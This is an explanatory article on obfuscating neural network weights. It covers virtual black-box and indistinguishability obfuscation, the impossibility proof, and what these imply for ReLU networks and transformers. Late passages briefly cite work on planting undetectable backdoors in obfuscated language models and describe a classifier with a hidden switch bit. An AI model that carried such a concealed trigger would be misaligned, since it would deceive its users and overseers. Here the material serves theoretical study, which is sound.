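# Cryptographic obfuscation of model weights and its theoretical limits

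## What does it mean to give away a model that can be run but not read?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer who wants others to use a trained network usually either keeps the weights on a server and answers queries, or publishes the weights, which lets anyone run the network, study its internals and retrain it for other purposes. Program obfuscation is the branch of cryptography that studies a third option, in which people run the code on their own machines but learn nothing from it except its outputs.

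The idea goes back to 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" might turn a readable encryption program into one that anyone could run but nobody could understand. Most later work uses the precise definitions in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), first presented at a conference in 2001. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation requires that the code reveal nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it on inputs of their choice, and the same paper proves that no method achieves this for all programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker guarantee. Cryptographers now know how to achieve it under reasonable assumptions, but with a running time that vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation*, calls "literally galactic".

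### A network as a program and as a circuit

A network's architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and which neurons feed which. The weights are the fixed numbers used in the calculation. To run the network on an input, a computer performs a forward pass, working through the layers in order. In a fully connected network, each layer takes the list h of values from the layer before and computes σ(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases (which count as weights in the broad sense), and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

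Two very small networks will serve as the example throughout. Each takes one number x, has two hidden neurons and produces one number.

| | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(6 − 2x) |
| Second hidden neuron | ReLU(3 − x) | ReLU(3x − 3) |
| Output | 6 × first + 2 × second | 1 × first + 2 × second |
| Hidden values at x = 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 |
| Output at x = 2 | 8 | 8 |

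The outputs agree at every x because N2 is N1 with its neurons rescaled and swapped. Multiplying everything that enters N1's first neuron by 3 multiplies its ReLU output by 3, and dividing its outgoing weight by 3, from 6 to 2, cancels the change. Doing the same to the other neuron with a factor of 2, then swapping the two neurons, gives N2. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that, within a broad class of well-behaved maps, reordering and positive rescaling are the only rewritings that preserve the output at every setting of a ReLU network's weights. Particular networks can have further equivalents.

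Theorems about obfuscation usually concern circuits, which are programs written as a fixed network of logic gates. A neural network is easy to convert into one. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2026), in *Fast quadrature of neural networks via #SAT*, describe an exact conversion for ReLU networks with rational weights, as a step towards a method of numerical integration. They first multiply each layer by a common denominator, so that only whole numbers remain, and write every intermediate value with B binary digits, where B is large enough to prevent overflow. Adding two such values takes a number of gates proportional to B. So does ReLU, which sets all the digits to zero if the sign bit marks a negative number. To multiply by a fixed weight of p digits, the circuit adds up shifted copies of the input, one for each 1 in the weight's binary form, which takes about p × B gates. The whole forward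 pass therefore takes roughly p × B gates for each weight. B grows with depth when the arithmetic is exact, but working models round their numbers as they go, and gates can do that too.

Compiling a network this way hides nothing. The weight 6 is 110 in binary, so the circuit for N1 multiplies a value by 6 by adding two copies of it, one shifted by one place and the other by two. Anyone who looks at the wiring can read off the 6. The circuits for N1 and N2 may differ in size by a few gates, but adding idle gates to the smaller one makes them equal, which matters below.

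### What the recipient can do

The adversary is whoever holds the file, and the owner can neither recall it nor monitor its use. The holder can run it on as many inputs as the hardware allows, stop a run at any gate, read or overwrite the value on any wire, or remove gates and see how the output changes. With N1 and N2 in plain form, one run at x = 2 is enough to tell them apart, because the hidden wires carry 1 and 1 in one case and 2 and 3 in the other.

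As vitalik points out, an obfuscated program cannot stop people from copying it, so it cannot keep a reliable record of its past. If the owner builds in a limit of a thousand queries, the recipient can get around it by restoring a fresh copy after the thousandth. The owner of an obfuscated model hands over the file and plays no further part. In private inference, by contrast, a server takes part in every query. Under *ENSI* (2025), a scheme for large language models, the user sends encrypted data and the weights stay on the server.

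The definitions limit the adversary only in computing time. A cryptographic scheme has a security parameter, λ, which its designers choose so that breaking the scheme should take about 2^λ steps; 100 and 120 are standard values. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^120 steps take some 40 billion years. In what follows, "efficient" means running in time polynomial in λ. Barak and colleagues use the size of the circuit in place of a separate λ, so anyone who wants more security pads the circuit before obfuscating it.

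### The three conditions

An obfuscator O is a randomised procedure that takes a circuit C and returns another circuit, O(C), subject to three conditions:

- Same function: O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is some fixed polynomial.
- Hidden workings: O(C) is unintelligible, in a sense that the definition has to make exact.

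Without the polynomial slowdown requirement, the problem would be trivial, because the owner could publish a table of the network's output on every possible input, and a table contains nothing beyond the function itself. Such a table is practical for N1, whose 8-bit inputs require only 256 entries, but a network that takes thousand-bit inputs would need 2^1000. The requirement is still loose, since a circuit of size n can grow to n^10 and satisfy it.

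VBB and iO share the first two conditions and differ only in the third.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The informal idea is that whatever someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, they could also have computed from query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. The formal version requires that for every efficient adversary A there exist an efficient simulator S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

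|Pr(A(O(C)) = 1) − Pr(S^C(1^|C|) = 1)| ≤ α(|C|).

On the left, A receives the obfuscated circuit, analyses it in any way, and returns one bit. The simulator S must return 1 with almost the same probability without receiving the code. It gets only the size of C, written 1^|C|, and query access to C, shown by the superscript in S^C. The gap between the two probabilities must be negligible, which means that as circuits grow, it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on), so a gap of 2^−n is small enough but 1/n^100 is not.

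Nobody runs the simulator S, but its existence shows that the obfuscated code O(C) did not help the adversary, who could have reached any conclusion drawn from O(C) by running S instead, without the file.

The adversary A may return only a single bit. Barak and colleagues also considered definitions that allow more output, and found that the most permissive are easily shown to be impossible. If A may return a long output, it can return O(C) itself, a working program for the function, and no simulator can match that when the function is hard to learn from queries. Allowing a single bit gives the weakest requirement, but it still covers every yes-or-no question about the original code.

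Suppose, then, that A tries to decide whether an obfuscated file came from N1 or from N2. The simulator gets the same answers to its queries in both cases, and the same size, so it returns 1 with the same probability in both. The adversary's probability lies within α of that figure for O(N1) and within α of it for O(N2). The two therefore differ by at most 2α, and the adversary can do hardly better than guess. (Strictly, "negligible" describes a family of ever larger circuits and means nothing for one pair of fixed size, so the reader should imagine both networks padded up to the chosen level of security.)

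VBB does not guarantee that the weights of N1 stay secret. N1's output follows the line 6 − 2x up to x = 1, then 4x up to x = 3, then 6x − 6. A few queries locate the two bends and the three slopes, and anyone who knows the architecture can then work out the weights, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. Rolnick and Kording, in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), show that the same is often possible for deeper ReLU networks. Barak and colleagues conclude more generally that if queries are enough to learn a function exactly, obfuscating it is trivial, since the owner can publish whatever the learning procedure produces. Even a file that lists the weights of N1 in a standard order and scale meets the VBB definition. The definition is a nontrivial requirement only for functions that cannot be learned exactly from queries, and the impossibility proof uses functions of that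 kind.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Here the third condition mentions neither a simulator nor query access. For every efficient adversary A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C1 and C2 that have the same size k and compute the same function,

|Pr(A(O(C1)) = 1) − Pr(A(O(C2)) = 1)| ≤ α(k).

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient test separates samples from them by more than a negligible margin. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) requires this of the obfuscator O's outputs on any two networks, N1 and N2, that have the same size and compute the same function. The requirement can be described as a game. The adversary chooses N1 and N2, knowing every weight in both, and gives them to the obfuscator's owner, who tosses a coin to pick one and returns an obfuscation of it. The adversary wins by naming the network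 that was picked, and iO means that no efficient adversary wins noticeably more than half the time. The networks must match in function and size because running the obfuscated file would expose a difference in function, and its length could expose a difference in size.

A simple obfuscator meets this condition for N1 and N2. It rescales each neuron so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1, then lists the neurons in the order of their bends. N1 is already in that form, and N2 turns into N1. Since both networks produce the same file, no adversary can tell which one it came from, even though the file displays every weight. The same approach works in principle for all circuits. Barak and colleagues note that an obfuscator could search the circuits of size |C| in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function as C. This search takes exponential time, and no one knows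 how to do it efficiently in general, so practical interest lies in obfuscators whose outputs look alike without being identical.

iO removes any trace of which version the owner started from. Suppose the developer sells N1 to one customer and N2 to another, so that the order of the neurons identifies the source of a leak. A customer can erase this mark by running the file through an indistinguishability obfuscator. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that efficient iO rules out even a weak kind of software watermark that leaves the program's function exactly unchanged.

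The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation gives no direct guarantee about programs that compute different functions. Suppose two large networks agree everywhere except on one secret input among 2^256. No efficient series of queries is likely to find that input, so a VBB obfuscator would make the two networks look the same. An indistinguishability obfuscator need not. For cases like this, Barak and colleagues proposed an intermediate notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which requires that anyone who can tell the two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they differ.

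### The best-possible theorem

The definition of iO barely mentions secrecy, so it is fair to ask whether iO protects anything worth protecting. Goldwasser and Rothblum gave the most useful answer in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*. An obfuscator O is best-possible if anything an efficient learner extracts from O(C1) could also be extracted efficiently from any circuit C2 of the same size that computes the same function. The simulator in this definition receives the full code of C2, while the VBB simulator had only queries. They prove that every efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is best-possible.

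To prove this, let L be any efficient procedure for extracting information from an obfuscated circuit. A simulator given C2 can obfuscate it to get O(C2) and run L on the result. By the definition of iO, O(C1) and O(C2) are indistinguishable. The outputs of L on them must be indistinguishable too, because otherwise running L and testing its output would tell the two obfuscations apart. So the simulator, starting from C2, produces output indistinguishable from what L would have produced from O(C1).

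The obfuscator has to be efficient because the simulator runs it. The alphabetical search is not efficient, so it may output a revealing small circuit that nobody could have found from C2 in reasonable time.

In the example, the theorem means that an efficient obfuscation of N1 reveals nothing that N2 in plain form does not. This assurance is modest here because N2 reveals nearly everything. It is strong when some equivalent program of the right size reveals little, even if the owner doesn't know what that program looks like.

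Barak and colleagues had already proved a closely related result. Suppose a better obfuscator, O′, exists. If C is padded with idle gates until it is as large as O′(C), the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so their iO obfuscations are indistinguishable. Obfuscating O′(C) reveals no more than O′(C) itself, since anyone who has O′(C) can apply iO to it. Applying iO to the padded circuit therefore hides as much as O′ would have. It follows that if any method turns some class of functions into true black boxes, iO with enough padding does too.

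The guarantee is still only relative to other programs, and sometimes all of those leak. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example with ordered binary decision diagrams, a restricted type of program that reads its input bits once, in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, which an efficient procedure can find, so outputting it is a perfect best-possible obfuscation among diagrams. If the function is a password check that returns 1 on one secret string and 0 on all others, queries would almost never find the string, yet anyone can read it off the smallest diagram. No other diagram would have hidden it, because anyone holding one could reduce it to the smallest form. A more general kind of circuit might still hide the string.

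## Why can't every program be turned into a black box?

Barak and colleagues prove that VBB obfuscation is impossible in general. They build functions that nobody can learn from queries, but anyone who holds a program for such a function, however scrambled, can extract a secret from it. The proof relies on the fact that code is a finite string, so whoever has it can feed it to another program as input, while someone who can only submit queries has no such string.

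### Running one program on another

Choose two secret strings α and β at random, each k bits long, and consider three programs:

- C(x) returns β if x = α, and k zeros on every other input.
- D(P) takes the code of a program P, runs P on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.
- Z(x) returns k zeros on every input.

Suppose someone receives an obfuscated copy of D and an obfuscated copy of either C or Z. They can tell whether the second program is C or Z by running O(D) on it. Obfuscation preserves function, so O(C) still returns β on α, and O(D) returns 1. Given O(Z), O(D) returns 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k.

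Query access to the same programs is almost useless. C returns only zeros unless the query is exactly α. D accepts any program as input, but a program written without knowledge of the secrets returns β on α with probability only 2^−k. If k = 128, a trillion queries have less than one chance in 10^26 of producing anything informative.

This adversary returns 1 with probability 1 for C and with probability 2^−k for Z. The simulator that VBB requires has only query access, so it behaves almost identically in the two cases and cannot match both probabilities.

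The argument so far uses two separately obfuscated programs, but the definition concerns one. Barak and colleagues therefore combine C and D into a single program F, which takes an extra bit b and computes C if b = 0 and D if b = 1. They combine Z and D into G in the same way. Querying F gives the same results as querying C and D. Anyone who holds O(F) can fix b at 0 to get a working copy of C and at 1 to get a working copy of D, then run the second copy on the first. This rules out VBB obfuscation for programs that accept inputs of any length.

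### Fitting the attack into a circuit

The attack fails for circuits because a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. Both halves that the adversary extracts from O(F) are about as large as O(F), so the description of the C half is too long to be an input to the D half. Giving D more input wires does not help, because that makes F larger, and O(F) grows with it.

Barak and colleagues get around this by changing D so that the adversary can evaluate the other half one gate at a time, under encryption. The new D contains a secret encryption key and answers three kinds of request:

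- Given a position i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns α if they spell out β, and zeros otherwise.

For example, let α = 101 and β = 011, and suppose the circuit for C computes t = (x₁ AND NOT x₂) AND x₃ and outputs the bits 0, t, t. The adversary asks D for the three encrypted bits of α, then sends back the first two with the operation "x AND NOT y". D returns an encrypted 1, although the adversary can't tell that it's a 1. The adversary then uses D to combine this bit with the third by AND, which gives an encrypted t, and to get an encrypted 0 from an operation that always yields 0. It submits the encrypted 0, t, t. D decrypts them to 011 and returns 101, which is α. Finally, the adversary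 runs the C half on 101 and gets a nonzero answer. If Z replaced C, the encrypted outputs would decrypt to 000 and the attack would produce only zeros.

An obfuscated circuit has many more gates than the original, arranged confusingly, but the adversary doesn't need to understand them. The adversary turns each gate into one request, consisting of two encrypted bits and a four-bit truth table. The length of a request doesn't depend on the size of the circuit.

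A simulator with query access can obtain the same encrypted bits of α and combine them in any way. It cannot run C on them, though, because it lacks C's gates and can query C only on unencrypted inputs. To find α it would have to break the encryption. Barak and colleagues prove that suitable encryption stays secure even when anyone can use D to compute on encrypted bits. Their example uses a pseudorandom function f_K, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key K. It encrypts a bit b as a random string r together with f_K(r) ⊕ b, where ⊕ adds two bits and drops the carry.

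Encryption of this kind exists exactly when there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of cryptography is based on the assumption that they exist. The theorem holds for efficient obfuscators without any assumption, because an efficient VBB obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function. It could hide a random bit behind a random password in a program that is easy to produce but hard to reverse. So if efficient VBB obfuscators existed, one-way functions would too, and the theorem would then rule the obfuscators out.

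Barak and colleagues extend the leak to the entire source code by adding a third program, which returns the complete code of D and another random string, γ, when given α. Anyone with a working copy of the combined program can then find α and rebuild the original source code, in time roughly quadratic in the copy's running time. Someone limited to queries cannot distinguish γ from random noise. Because every program that computes the function reveals the source code, obfuscation fails even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time, or only has to hide a single agreed bit.

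### Approximate, shallow and cryptographic programs

Barak and colleagues also consider whether obfuscation becomes possible if the obfuscated program may make mistakes. On each input, it must give the right answer except with some small probability ε over the obfuscator's random choices. The attack above can fail against such an obfuscator. The adversary's requests to D depend on the gates of the other half, so the obfuscator could predict those requests and make D answer exactly those wrongly. Barak and colleagues therefore redesign D so that the adversary can add fresh randomness to every request, which makes the encrypted bits unpredictable. The obfuscator can still anticipate the two underlying bits and the operation, but there are only 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so each request goes wrong with probability at most 64ε.

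This left open obfuscators whose output is right on most inputs and reliably wrong on the rest. Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography*, ruled these out using what they call robust unobfuscatable functions. Someone who can only query such a function can't learn its secret key, but anyone with a program that agrees with the function on slightly more than half of all inputs can recover the key. Half is the natural limit, because a program that agrees on fewer inputs no longer determines which function it came from. Their proof assumes trapdoor permutations, which are one-way functions that rearrange their inputs and are easy to invert with a secret. Assuming only one-way functions, they also rule out obfuscated programs that refuse to answer almost every input but are correct when they do answer.

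Restricting the programs to simple circuits helps little. If factoring a certain kind of large number is hard, the counterexamples fit into TC0, the class of circuits with a constant number of layers and polynomially many threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, which makes it similar to a simple artificial neuron. The counterexamples need about as much computing power as a pseudorandom function, so a class of circuits too weak to contain them is also too weak for much of cryptography.

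Dropping the VBB definition and aiming directly at an application does not help either. Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler was meant to turn secret-key encryption into public-key encryption. Barak and colleagues construct a secure secret-key scheme for which this fails, because the key can be recovered from any program that encrypts. They do the same for digital signatures. Their signature on a message m has three parts: an ordinary signature with key SK, the output of an unobfuscatable program on m, and SK ⊕ γ, where γ is that program's hidden string. Someone who only sees signatures cannot find γ, so the last part looks random, but someone who holds any signing program can extract γ and then SK. A similar construction gives unobfuscatable pseudorandom functions. Public-key encryption still exists, but no general method can produce it by obfuscating an arbitrary secret-key scheme.

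Quantum computers do not make general black-box obfuscation possible either. Alagic and Fefferman extended the impossibility argument to quantum circuits, but only for obfuscated programs that can be used repeatedly, and the first run may destroy a program stored in a quantum state. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) rules out a general quantum obfuscator for classical circuits.

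### Are the counterexamples too contrived to matter?

Nobody would write C and D for a practical purpose, and Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived". The unobfuscatable signature scheme is an ordinary scheme modified to put its own key in the output. One could therefore accept the theorem and still believe that every program anyone wants to protect can be protected. Canetti and Wee had provided some evidence for this view by showing how to obfuscate password checks under various assumptions.

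Goldwasser and Kalai's *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) argues against virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation by considering an adversary who has other information besides the obfuscated program, as people usually do in practice. For example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel, and a month later gives him another for messages about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so a useful definition has to guarantee that the second remains a black box to someone who already has the first. The paper therefore gives the adversary and the simulator the same extra string, called auxiliary input, and requires VBB to hold for every such string.

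Under this definition, the impossibility extends to ordinary cryptography. It affects functions with high pseudo-entropy, whose values on some modest list of inputs appear to any efficient test to contain a great deal of true randomness. Pseudorandom functions have this property, as do secure encryption and randomised signature schemes that draw their random choices from a pseudorandom function. Goldwasser and Kalai also consider programs that compute such a function on x only for a user who supplies a solution to a puzzle encoded in x. If the puzzles come from an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check), no method can obfuscate these programs, even when the auxiliary input was fixed before the owner chose the key.

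In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, no family of functions with high enough pseudo-entropy has a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator that withstands auxiliary input, meaning an extra string given to the attacker. In their proof, this string is an iO-obfuscated program K. It accepts any circuit up to a certain size, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and returns the results scrambled by a pseudorandom function with a hidden key. Someone who holds an obfuscated program can feed it to K and get the scrambled value. Someone with only query access can collect the same results but can't get that value from K, because the results are too random to compress into a circuit small enough for K to accept.

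The proof needs iO to show that K's code doesn't help either. It replaces the function's results with a truly random list Y. Almost certainly no small circuit produces Y, so K behaves the same on every permitted circuit even if the scrambled value it assigns to Y is changed. iO makes the obfuscations of two versions of K with the same behaviour indistinguishable. The obfuscated K therefore cannot help anyone compute the scrambled value for Y, or for the function's real results, which look just like Y.

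This impossibility result matters even if K is as contrived as C and D were and an attacker is unlikely to come across such a file. The VBB definition requires that a simulator exist for every adversary, but not that there be any way to find it. Bitansky and colleagues prove that remaining secure against adversaries with auxiliary input is equivalent to having one universal simulator that works for every adversary when given that adversary's code. If iO exists, this more constructive form of VBB is therefore impossible for all the functions just described. The original definition might still be achievable for an ordinary encryption scheme, but its guarantee would be weaker than it sounds, because someone could break the obfuscation in practice without anyone learning how to break the hardness assumption behind it.

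The objection still partly holds for programs that are not cryptographic. These results do not cover functions without high pseudo-entropy, and Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator for password checks is also secure when the attacker has auxiliary input chosen independently of the password.

### Idealised models

Cryptographers often analyse a scheme by assuming that everyone can query an idealised component called an oracle. In the random oracle model, this is a truly random function, which a real system replaces with a hash function such as SHA-3. An obfuscated program that calls an oracle is not a complete circuit, so the adversary cannot evaluate all of it gate by gate under encryption, and the 2001 proof does not apply. With a strong enough oracle, VBB obfuscation becomes easy. Barak and colleagues describe an oracle that stores circuits, returns a random label for each, and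 runs a stored circuit for anyone who presents its label, which is much like keeping the program on a server.

Random oracles are not strong enough. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, show how to turn any obfuscator that uses one into an obfuscator that doesn't, at the cost of some errors:

1. Run the obfuscator, inventing a random answer whenever it consults the oracle.
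2. Run the resulting program on many random inputs, keeping the answers consistent, and write down every oracle question it asks, with the answer.
3. Publish the program with this list. When a later run asks a question that is not on the list, the program uses a random answer.

The list reveals nothing new, because anyone with the obfuscated program and the oracle could have compiled it. A later run can go wrong only if it makes a query that the obfuscator made in step 1 and that did not appear in step 2. About sq/δ tests keep the added error rate below δ, where s is the size of the obfuscated program and q is the number of queries the obfuscator made. The result is an approximate obfuscator with no oracle, which Bitansky and Paneth had already proved cannot exist for all programs.

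*On the Impossibility of Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation in Idealized Models* (Mahmoody, Mohammed and Nematihaji) extends this method to richer oracles. One is the generic group model, in which people see only random labels for the elements of an algebraic group and must ask the oracle to combine them. Another provides random trapdoor permutations, which are enough to build public-key encryption. General VBB obfuscation is impossible with either oracle, again assuming that trapdoor permutations exist in the real world.

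The answer changes with idealised graded encodings, a generalisation of multilinear maps. In this model, an oracle hides numbers behind labels and lets anyone add and multiply the hidden values up to a fixed degree and test whether a result is zero. *Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation for All Circuits via Generic Graded Encoding* (Brakerski and Rothblum, 2013) constructs a VBB obfuscator for every polynomial-size circuit in this model, under standard cryptographic assumptions and a conjecture about how far certain hard problems can be sped up. The construction multiplies values to a degree that grows with the circuit. *Impossibility of VBB Obfuscation with Ideal Constant-Degree Graded Encodings* (Pass and shelat, 2015) proves that no constant degree is enough.

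The positive result is consistent with the 2001 theorem, but it cannot fully hold once real code replaces the oracle, because the obfuscated program is then a complete circuit again and the attack with D works on it. The idealised proof still shows that an attacker must exploit something the ideal model leaves out, such as the details of the particular encoding or the fact that the finished program is itself a string of code.

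### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem provides no test for whether a given program leaks, and many useful programs may still have secure obfuscations. Barak and colleagues expect little from limiting the programs' computing power, since the impossibility result already holds for programs in TC0. They see more promise in limiting what the programs do, with password checking as the standard example.

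The impossibility result also doesn't rule out weaker definitions, such as indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An indistinguishability obfuscator applied to F, the circuit that joins C to the encrypting version of D, would meet its definition even though anyone holding the obfuscated circuit could still recover α with the same gate-by-gate attack.

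## What do these definitions mean for a neural network?

The impossibility theorem for virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation covers neural networks as a class. The simplest artificial neuron, a threshold neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed level and 0 otherwise. A threshold gate does the same, since repeating or negating its input wires acts like whole-number weights. Any circuit in TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits, is therefore a neural network with a fixed number of layers. A ReLU network can imitate it by using two ReLU neurons in place of each threshold neuron, because for a whole number z, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is negative.

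### A network with a secret input

The program C from the impossibility proof returns β on the input α and zeros on everything else. With α = 101 and β = 011, it needs one hidden neuron:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), with outputs 0, h, h.

On the input 101, the sum is 1, so the network returns 011. Every wrong bit lowers the sum by 1, so h is 0 on the other seven inputs. For a longer α, each weight is 1 where α has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the bias is 1 minus the number of ones. Anyone who can see the weights can read off both secrets, but someone who can only query the network would almost never find a 128-bit α.

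That last claim holds only if the network accepts nothing but bits. An ordinary network accepts any real numbers. The input (3, 0, 0) makes h equal to 2, which shows that the first bit of α is 1. The input (0, 3, 0) gives 0, so the second bit is 0. An attacker can find a 128-bit secret this way with 128 queries. A first layer of threshold neurons that rounds each input to 0 or 1 prevents this attack. How much an attacker can learn from queries therefore depends on which inputs the program accepts, as well as on its behaviour on the intended ones.

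This small network is a password check with a longer output, and it is not enough on its own to prove impossibility. The counterexample combines it with D, the program that computes on encrypted bits. Barak and colleagues fit D into constant depth by using a pseudorandom function that Naor and Reingold had built from threshold gates. That function is secure if it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, or if the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard one in cryptography, holds. Under either assumption, some constant-depth networks have no VBB obfuscation. This is true even if the obfuscator may return a much deeper network, because the gate-by-gate attack works at any depth.

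### Transformers

Large language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network, often with ReLU neurons, that processes each position separately. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the text. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) shows that a transformer with d layers has an equivalent threshold circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the depth needed to add up a list of numbers. The proof assumes arithmetic precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

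These upper bounds leave open the possibility that transformers are too weak to compute the counterexamples. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a matching lower bound. With enough blank tokens added to the input, fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC0 for which a simple rule generates the circuits. The blank tokens serve as working memory. Each stands for one way of filling in the variables of a logical formula, and attention averages over them to find the fraction that make the formula true. Comparing that fraction with one half gives a majority vote, which is a threshold gate.

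*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a more direct construction. It writes a circuit's wiring into the transformer's parameters and position encodings (the numbers that mark each token's place in the text), and uses two transformer layers for each layer of gates. Applied to the counterexamples, the construction would put their secret strings among these parameters and encodings. Therefore, under the same assumptions, no VBB obfuscator works for every transformer with padding.

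The result depends on how precision scales. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers whose precision stays constant as inputs grow recognise only languages in AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates. AC0 is one of the few classes that Barak and colleagues' theorem does not cover. Both classes describe how a family of models behaves as it grows, so neither strictly describes a single real model, which has a fixed precision and a maximum input length.

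Letting a model compute for longer makes it more powerful. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with padding reaches TC^d, a class defined by circuits of depth about log^d n, if it repeats a block of layers about log^d n times on an input of length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens before answering can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The transformer writes down each step of the computation, and to read a memory cell, it uses attention to find the most recent step that visited that cell.

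### Could a trained model be a counterexample?

All of these results are about what some choice of weights can compute, but developers want to protect the weights that training produces. No theorem shows whether an ordinary image classifier or language model has a property that anyone could compute from any code for it but not from queries alone.

These definitions are meaningful only for a family of models. A single fixed model trivially satisfies the VBB definition, since the simulator could have the whole model built in. The family might be every model that a given training procedure could produce from different data and random starting weights.

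Training a model to recognise tumours or predict text does not reward the secret strings and encrypted computation that the counterexample needs, and this is the best reason to think trained models are safe. A weaker argument is that models learn from examples, which suggests that much of what a model does can be learned from queries, and code cannot reveal much more about a function that queries already reveal. But learning a task from examples is easier than reproducing one particular model exactly, including its mistakes.

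"Produced by gradient descent" is also too broad a description to exclude the counterexamples. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, cite a theorem that gradient descent, on a suitably designed network with suitable starting weights, can match any polynomial-time learning procedure for yes-or-no questions about bit strings. A developer could also build a counterexample by giving an accurate classifier an extra input bit that switches it to the combined program F. The result would classify as well as before, but any code for it would reveal F's secrets.

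General-purpose language models can run other programs, as D can, and the case against obfuscating trained models starts from this ability. Suppose a model has a password in a hidden prompt and will run submitted code on that password. Someone who holds the obfuscated model could submit the model's own code to it piece by piece, much as the attacker in the proof does.

The ability to run code is not enough, however. Developers can publish an interpreter as is if it contains no secrets. A model that ran any program on its password and reported the result would reveal the password through queries too, because a user could submit a program that returns its first letter. D's encryption prevents this kind of leak, but an ordinary model has no reason to contain similar encryption. The concern is more serious when developers build cryptographic keys into a model themselves. A narrow classifier seems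 less likely to have such a leak, but a security proof would still have to specify exactly which models it covers.

### Which networks does iO treat as the same?

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) avoids this uncertainty because its definition can hold for all circuits. Kalavasis and colleagues, whose main subject is hidden backdoors, describe applying it to a network by converting the network to a circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back.

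The first conversion keeps k binary digits of each input. If changing the inputs by at most δ changes the output by at most Lδ, the circuit's output is within L/2^k of the original, or about 0.0001 when L = 100 and k = 20. Converting back adds an error of similar size. Language models don't need the input rounding because their inputs are tokens from a finite list.

The iO guarantee covers only circuits that agree exactly on every input, so an error that makes two circuits differ by 0.0001 voids it, even though the difference may not matter to users. The networks N1 and N2 from the opening example compute the same function in exact arithmetic. At x = 2.5, the hidden values are 1.5 and 0.5 in N1 and 1 and 4.5 in N2, and both networks output 10. If the hardware rounds hidden values down to whole numbers, N1 outputs 6 and N2 outputs 9. The networks then compute different functions, so iO is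 not guaranteed to hide which one the owner started from.

Floating-point arithmetic, which most models use, has subtler versions of this problem. Rescaling a neuron by a power of two normally doesn't affect rounding, but rescaling by 3 can. Reordering many neurons can change the last digit of a sum, since rounded addition depends on the order of the terms. Even in exact arithmetic, rescaling fails for some activation functions. Deng and colleagues point out that it works for ReLU but not for the older sigmoid and tanh functions, although reordering works for all three.

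Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, usually changes some outputs. iO therefore doesn't guarantee that an obfuscated 4-bit model looks like an obfuscation of its 16-bit original, or that a fine-tuned model looks like its parent. An owner can deal with rounding by choosing the number format first and obfuscating the resulting circuit. The guarantee then covers every circuit of the same size whose outputs match bit for bit. Checking for such a match is hard in general. Goldwasser and Rothblum note that even for simple logical formulas, deciding whether two of them always agree is coNP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

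Sampling raises a different problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a language model's forward pass is deterministic, and randomness usually enters only when software picks the next token from the model's probabilities. The owner has to decide where that randomness comes from. If the user supplies it as a number between 0 and 1, the user can find each point where the chosen token changes, to within one part in a million, with about 20 queries. The user then learns the obfuscated model's probabilities, not just samples from them.

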